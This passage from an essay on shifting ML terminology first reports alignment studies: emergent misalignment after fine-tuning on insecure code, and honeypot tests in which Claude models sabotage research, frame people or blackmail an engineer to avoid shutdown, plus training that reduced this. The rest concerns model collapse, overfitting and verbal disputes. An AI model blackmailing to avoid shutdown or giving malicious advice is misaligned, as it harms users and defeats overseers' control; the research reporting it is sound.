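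With language models, the unwanted trait can be much broader than the training that produced it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, for example because they gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

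The researchers also trained a version of the model on examples in which users asked for the insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The code had the same flaws, but this version gave almost no misaligned answers to the open questions, so the flaws alone don't explain the change. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly give a user unsafe code.

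Qureshi introduces a podcast interview with Owain Evans, who led the research team, by listing other results of small changes to training data. Models suggested stealing cargo from ships, put Hitler's cabinet on the guest list for a historical dinner party, and wrote a story about travelling back in time to kill Einstein as a baby. This is strong generalization in the psychologists' sense from Langley's footnote, because a response learned in one situation appears in many others, but hardly anyone would call it a success.

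Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them ordinary alignment training with demonstrations of good behaviour. Two models given the same demonstrations could adopt different values because the earlier documents differed. The demonstrations were compatible with both sets of values, much as the CoinRun levels were compatible with both goals.

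### Good conduct that carries over

Broad generalization is just as useful to people who want to improve a model's behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would make Anthropic's Claude models behave well in situations that the training didn't cover. Their main tests were honeypots, fictional scenarios that give an AI agent a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Depending on the scenario, the agent could sabotage research, frame someone for a crime, or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

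The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI resisted the temptation. This reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the training examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text of this kind.

They then tried examples in which the AI faced no temptation itself but gave careful advice to a user with a dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the honeypots as training on 85 million tokens of the honeypot examples with reasons. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour.

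The advice had to be good, however. Claude Sonnet 4 itself wrote the answers, then revised each one to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that revision, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The subject of the conversations was the same either way, so the reasoning in the revised answers seems to be what carried over to the honeypots.

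Training directly on honeypots could even be harmful, because it can improve the test score without improving behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had received such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues say that the good behaviour may not generalize, where a critic of benchmarks might say that Sonnet 4.5 had overfitted to the honeypots.

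Anthropic pretrained the models before publishing the honeypots, so the models couldn't have seen these scenarios. But pretraining included science fiction about AI systems that turn on people, and the researchers suspect that a model may treat a honeypot as the beginning of such a story. Two findings support this. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

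The results come mostly from two of Anthropic's smaller types of model and a few kinds of scenario. The researchers can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests don't cover. They suggest several explanations for why the training carried over, but haven't established which is right.

Alignment researchers also use "generalize" in several senses. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce faults such as deception. They report that the best methods generalize to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. In the first two cases, a trained model behaves well on new tests. In the third, the method still works when researchers train a larger model with it, which could be true even if neither model behaves well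 outside the tests.

Seven months after the advice experiments, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, since Kutasov and colleagues found that the most obvious training barely worked even on scenarios much like the training examples, and they had to try many variants to find one that generalized. Lindsey's team studies what happens inside models, partly to predict how a given kind of training will affect a model's behaviour before the model is used.

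## Telling a dispute about words from a dispute about facts

Two researchers who argue about whether a model has overfitted may expect different results from the next experiment, or they may expect the same results but describe them differently. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a way to tell the two cases apart.

Chalmers begins with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees on where the man and the squirrel were, so once they separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

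### Banning the word

Chalmers's test works as follows:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Ask the two sides to state their disagreement, or part of it, in other words.
3. If they still disagree, the dispute is at least partly about something other than the word. If they can't find anything to disagree about, it was probably verbal.

If the new statement contains another word that the two sides may be using differently, they can ban that one too. When the argument is about a definition, Chalmers suggests replacing the word with numbered versions. Suppose a model has a training error of 0% and a test error of 5%, and every simpler model does worse on the test. One researcher says the model overfits, and another denies it. They can use "overfits-1" to mean that the gap between the two errors is large, and "overfits-2" to mean that a simpler model would predict better. Both can then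 agree that the model overfits-1 but doesn't overfit-2.

The test starts from a disagreement, so it misses cases where two people both say that a model generalizes but mean different things. Chalmers also thinks that a few words, such as "ought" and "conscious", may be too basic to replace. People could then disagree about something real but have no other words for stating the disagreement. This problem is unlikely to arise with "overfitting", because researchers can talk about error rates instead.

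A dispute can be verbal and still matter. Laws and contracts attach consequences to particular words, so GEMA and OpenAI couldn't simply avoid the word "reproduction". Astronomers who argued about whether Pluto is a planet agreed on its size and orbit. Chalmers thinks they were arguing about how people ought to use the word "planet", given its role in science and culture.

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, use the term "metalinguistic negotiation" for an argument about how a word should be used. In their example, two cooks taste the same chili and agree on how hot it is, but one calls it spicy and the other doesn't. If they settle on "spicy", they will probably add no more chili powder. Similarly, two evaluators may agree that a summary contains a true statement missing from its source and still argue about whether to call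 the statement a hallucination, because developers will try to eliminate whatever a benchmark counts as one.

Marques (2017) objects in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating the use of a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The evaluators might disagree about what readers need from a summary without arguing over the word. They might also argue over the word only because they want their scores to match an older benchmark. Anyone who finds a negotiation over a word therefore still has to ask what each side wants from it.

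### Eight kinds of model collapse

"Model collapse" refers to the decay that some researchers predict when developers train models on the output of earlier models. Scientific American warned in 2023 that even a little AI-written text in the training data "eventually becomes poisonous" to a model. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) quote this warning in the position paper *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*. They went through 28 research papers by hand and found eight definitions of collapse. Many papers didn't state any definition, and some used several. The team then forecast what will happen under realistic conditions:

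| What counts as collapse | Forecast by Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Average error on real data rises catastrophically | won't happen |
| Average error rises at all | no separate forecast |
| Average error grows without limit over the generations | won't happen |
| Outputs lose all their variety | no separate forecast, but extremely slow in a simple model |
| Extra data improves models at a different rate than before | may happen |
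| Whole kinds of real example disappear or blur together | will happen to an unknown extent |
| Rare real examples disappear | will happen to an unknown extent |
| Models produce examples unlike any real ones | no separate forecast |

(They call the last kind "hallucinated data". The reference standard there is the distribution of real data, so even a true sentence could qualify.)

The forecast of unlimited error depends heavily on what happens to old data. In early studies, researchers discarded all the data after each generation and trained the next model only on the latest model's output. Suppose a simple model estimates a population's average height from 100 people, and heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm. The expected squared error of this first estimate is 10²/100 = 1 cm². The next model makes its estimate from 100 invented heights, scattered around the first estimate with the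 same standard deviation. Each generation adds another 1 cm², so the expected squared error after t generations is t cm², which grows without limit.

If the invented heights join the old ones instead of replacing them, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole and has less influence. The expected squared error is then

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t² cm²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 cm², even though the share of real heights falls towards zero. Schaeffer and colleagues cite proofs and experiments that show the same contrast in other models. They consider accumulation more realistic because nobody deletes the internet after training a model.

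One exchange they describe resembles the argument about the squirrel. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) repeatedly trained a generator of face images on data that included its own output. The generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

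Both teams could say, without using the word "collapse", that the error doubled and then levelled off. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues also wrote that accumulating data "does not merely delay" collapse, a prediction about later generations that more training could test. The teams could also disagree about whether doubling the error is acceptable, which depends on what the images are for.

A word's meaning can even change within a paper. Shumailov and colleagues (2023) defined early collapse as losing rare examples and late collapse as blending different kinds together. In one experiment, they repeatedly trained a small language model on its own output, and its error rose, then fell back to 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this result fits neither definition. Shumailov and colleagues called it collapse because later models wrote things that the original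 model never would have.

Unlike *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) recommends one definition over the others. By its definition, a model collapses if a long enough series of generations is almost certain to end up at least some fixed distance from the truth. The paper argues that developers of large language models care about the single series they run, so an average over many imaginary series gives them little guidance.

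In the heights example, suppose each generation replaces the old data and also re-estimates the standard deviation. After 400 generations, the standard deviation has typically shrunk from 10 cm to about 1.3 cm, and the estimated average has almost stopped changing. The expected squared error still grows by 1 cm² per generation, but only because of a few series in which the standard deviation happened to grow. A developer who runs one series will probably see the variety disappear rather than the error grow without limit. Banning the word "collapse" wouldn't end this argument, because the disagreement is about which quantity developers should watch.

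Other replies concern facts. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) agrees that the field has no general definition of collapse, but cites studies in which larger models and datasets made collapse worse, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues expect growing datasets to help. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) supports their claim that collapse is not inevitable. It studies networks of models that learn from one another and finds that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, as long as the other model learned only from stable sources.

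### "Overfit as much as possible"

In April 2026 the statistician Bob Carpenter published a blog post, *In ML, everyone’s Humpty Dumpty*, about statistical terms that have changed meaning in machine learning. "Bias" usually means expected error in statistics, but machine learning researchers also use it for the constant term in a regression. "Inference" now often means running a trained model to get an output. Carpenter also mentions "causal", which people now apply to any model that predicts the next item from earlier ones. A commenter replied that econometricians had used the word in a similar way for decades.

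Overfitting isn't on Carpenter's list, but commenters argued about it. One side said the key insight was that "you want to overfit as much as possible", and linked to an article on double descent. The other side called this "completely wrong" and said that a network trained without early stopping would do terribly on the test set if it used full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step. The first side answered that very large models can fit their training data perfectly and still generalize, so it might be clearer to say that the concept of overfitting no longer applies. The other side dismissed this as a "pointless semantic argument".

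Part of the dispute was about words. Stated without the word "overfit", the first side's advice is to use a network large enough to fit every training example. The other side accepts this if the developer also uses regularization, such as a penalty on large weights. The first side accepts that regularization can still help a network that fits its training data perfectly, so the two sides would give a developer much the same advice.

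They still disagree about what happens without regularization. One side says a very large network is then "essentially guaranteed" to "fail spectacularly on new data", and the other says this is incorrect. Both sides can state their claims without the word "overfit", and an experiment could test them. They would choose a large network and a dataset, agree on what test error counts as spectacular failure, and train with full batches and no regularization until the training error stopped falling.

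Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 without a weight penalty or altered copies of the images. It fitted all its training images and still labelled about 86% of the test images correctly. This is some evidence against the claim that such a network is almost guaranteed to fail spectacularly, but it doesn't settle the argument, because they trained the network on small batches, which the second side counts as a form of regularization. A good score with full batches would refute the claim for that network and dataset, but a bad score would leave open how other networks behave.

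The second side also objected that the slogan would mislead anyone who didn't already understand the idea behind it. This is a dispute about how to use a word, but part of it is factual, because someone could show the slogan to beginners and see whether they turn regularization off.

### How people cooperate without agreeing on meanings

Context usually makes the meaning clear. A statistician who reads that a network layer has 512 biases will understand that these are parameters, not systematic errors. Carpenter's complaint is that the changes make papers harder to read, which slows readers down but needn't lead them to false conclusions.

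Flexible meanings can even help people cooperate. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines a zoology museum in Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, needed animals from amateur collectors and trappers, money from a patron and support from university administrators. These people had different aims and didn't need to share Grinnell's theories of evolution. They cooperated through what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognize. One was the state of California. The collectors' maps showed trails and campsites, while the biologists' maps showed ecological zones within the same outline.

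In *Trading Zone*, the historian of science Peter Galison describes a similar case in physics. In the early 1900s, Einstein, Lorentz, Abraham and Poincaré disagreed about what an electron's mass was. Lorentz and Abraham thought it came entirely from the electron's own electromagnetic field, and Einstein didn't. Yet all four accepted that they could test their theories against each other by measuring how electric and magnetic fields deflected fast electrons. When early results went against Lorentz, he wrote that he was "at the end of my Latin", meaning at a loss. Einstein doubted that the experimenter had done the work properly, but he accepted that it was relevant. Galison calls the area where such groups coordinate their work a trading zone.

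By analogy, theorists and privacy researchers could work on the same language model without agreeing on what memorization is. But the people in these two histories shared methods or measurements as well as a word. The physicists had the same measurements to argue about. At the museum, Grinnell made collectors record each animal's habitat and time of capture in a standard format, and Star and Griesemer consider these standard methods as important to the museum's success as the boundary objects. Star later complains in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !* (2010) that people who borrow the concept often concentrate on its flexibility and neglect the rest.

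When a headline gives a hallucination rate without the formula or the questions behind it, readers can only guess from the word "hallucination" what was measured. Developers who use the benchmark every day are less likely to misread the figure because they know the denominator.

Researchers can also pick up a word through citations without learning its definition. A commenter on Carpenter's post recalled reviewing a paper by an eminent cosmologist and a younger colleague, who had used "non-parametric" statistics to fit some data. They took the name literally and assumed their method had no parameters to adjust. Carpenter remarks that, to a statistician, the term can mean that a model has a great many parameters.

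The mistake can make a poor fit look good. Suppose a researcher fits a curve with 20 adjustable parameters to 25 measurements. If the curve is right, the squared errors, each divided by the expected noise, should add up to about 25 − 20 = 5, so a total of 15 suggests a poor fit. Someone who thinks the method has no parameters will compare 15 with 25 and conclude that the fit is good. The commenter rejected the paper.

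Expert testimony carries a similar risk, because a judge may not know that a familiar word has a technical sense. In Munich, GEMA and OpenAI defined "memorization" differently, which made the problem obvious. If both sides had used the word in the same technical sense, the judges would have had less reason to ask what it meant.

### What would show that changed meanings do harm

Audits show that definitions vary. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers on model collapse, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found 31 frameworks for hallucination. But readers may look up the definition or work it out from the experiment, so these counts don't show how often readers misunderstand the terms. Langley suspected in 1986 that the two senses of "generalization" led researchers to overlook useful methods, but this was a suspicion, not a measured effect.

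An experiment that tests what readers conclude would give better evidence. Model X answered 20 of 100 questions wrongly but had a hallucination rate of 50% per miss. Researchers could give one group of readers the model's accuracy and its "hallucination rate", and give another group the same two figures but replace the term with its formula. Both groups would estimate how many of the 100 questions the model answered wrongly. If the first group said 50 much more often than the second, the term would have misled them.

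That result alone wouldn't show that a change of meaning caused the confusion, since an unfamiliar term might confuse people just as much. The researchers would need a third group that saw an invented term in place of "hallucination rate". They could also compare readers from different fields. If older senses cause the confusion, people who learned "hallucination" in summarization should make different mistakes from people who learned it from chatbots, and each group's mistakes should fit the sense it knows.

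Researchers could run another test by sampling papers that cite a result about memorization and checking whether each one describes the result correctly by the original paper's definition. Authors misreport results for many reasons, so researchers would also need the error rate for similar results described with a stable term, such as "test error". A higher rate for "memorization" would suggest that the word's ambiguity does harm, especially if authors were swapping one known sense for another.

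The exchange over the face generator is more direct evidence of misunderstanding than a count of definitions, because Schaeffer and colleagues traced opposite conclusions about the same graph to two different definitions. The cosmologists' paper is evidence of a more serious harm, because the cosmologists misjudged their own results, but this account relies on one reviewer's memory. These cases show that such misunderstandings happen, but not how often they happen or how often they change a decision about which model to use or what to publish.
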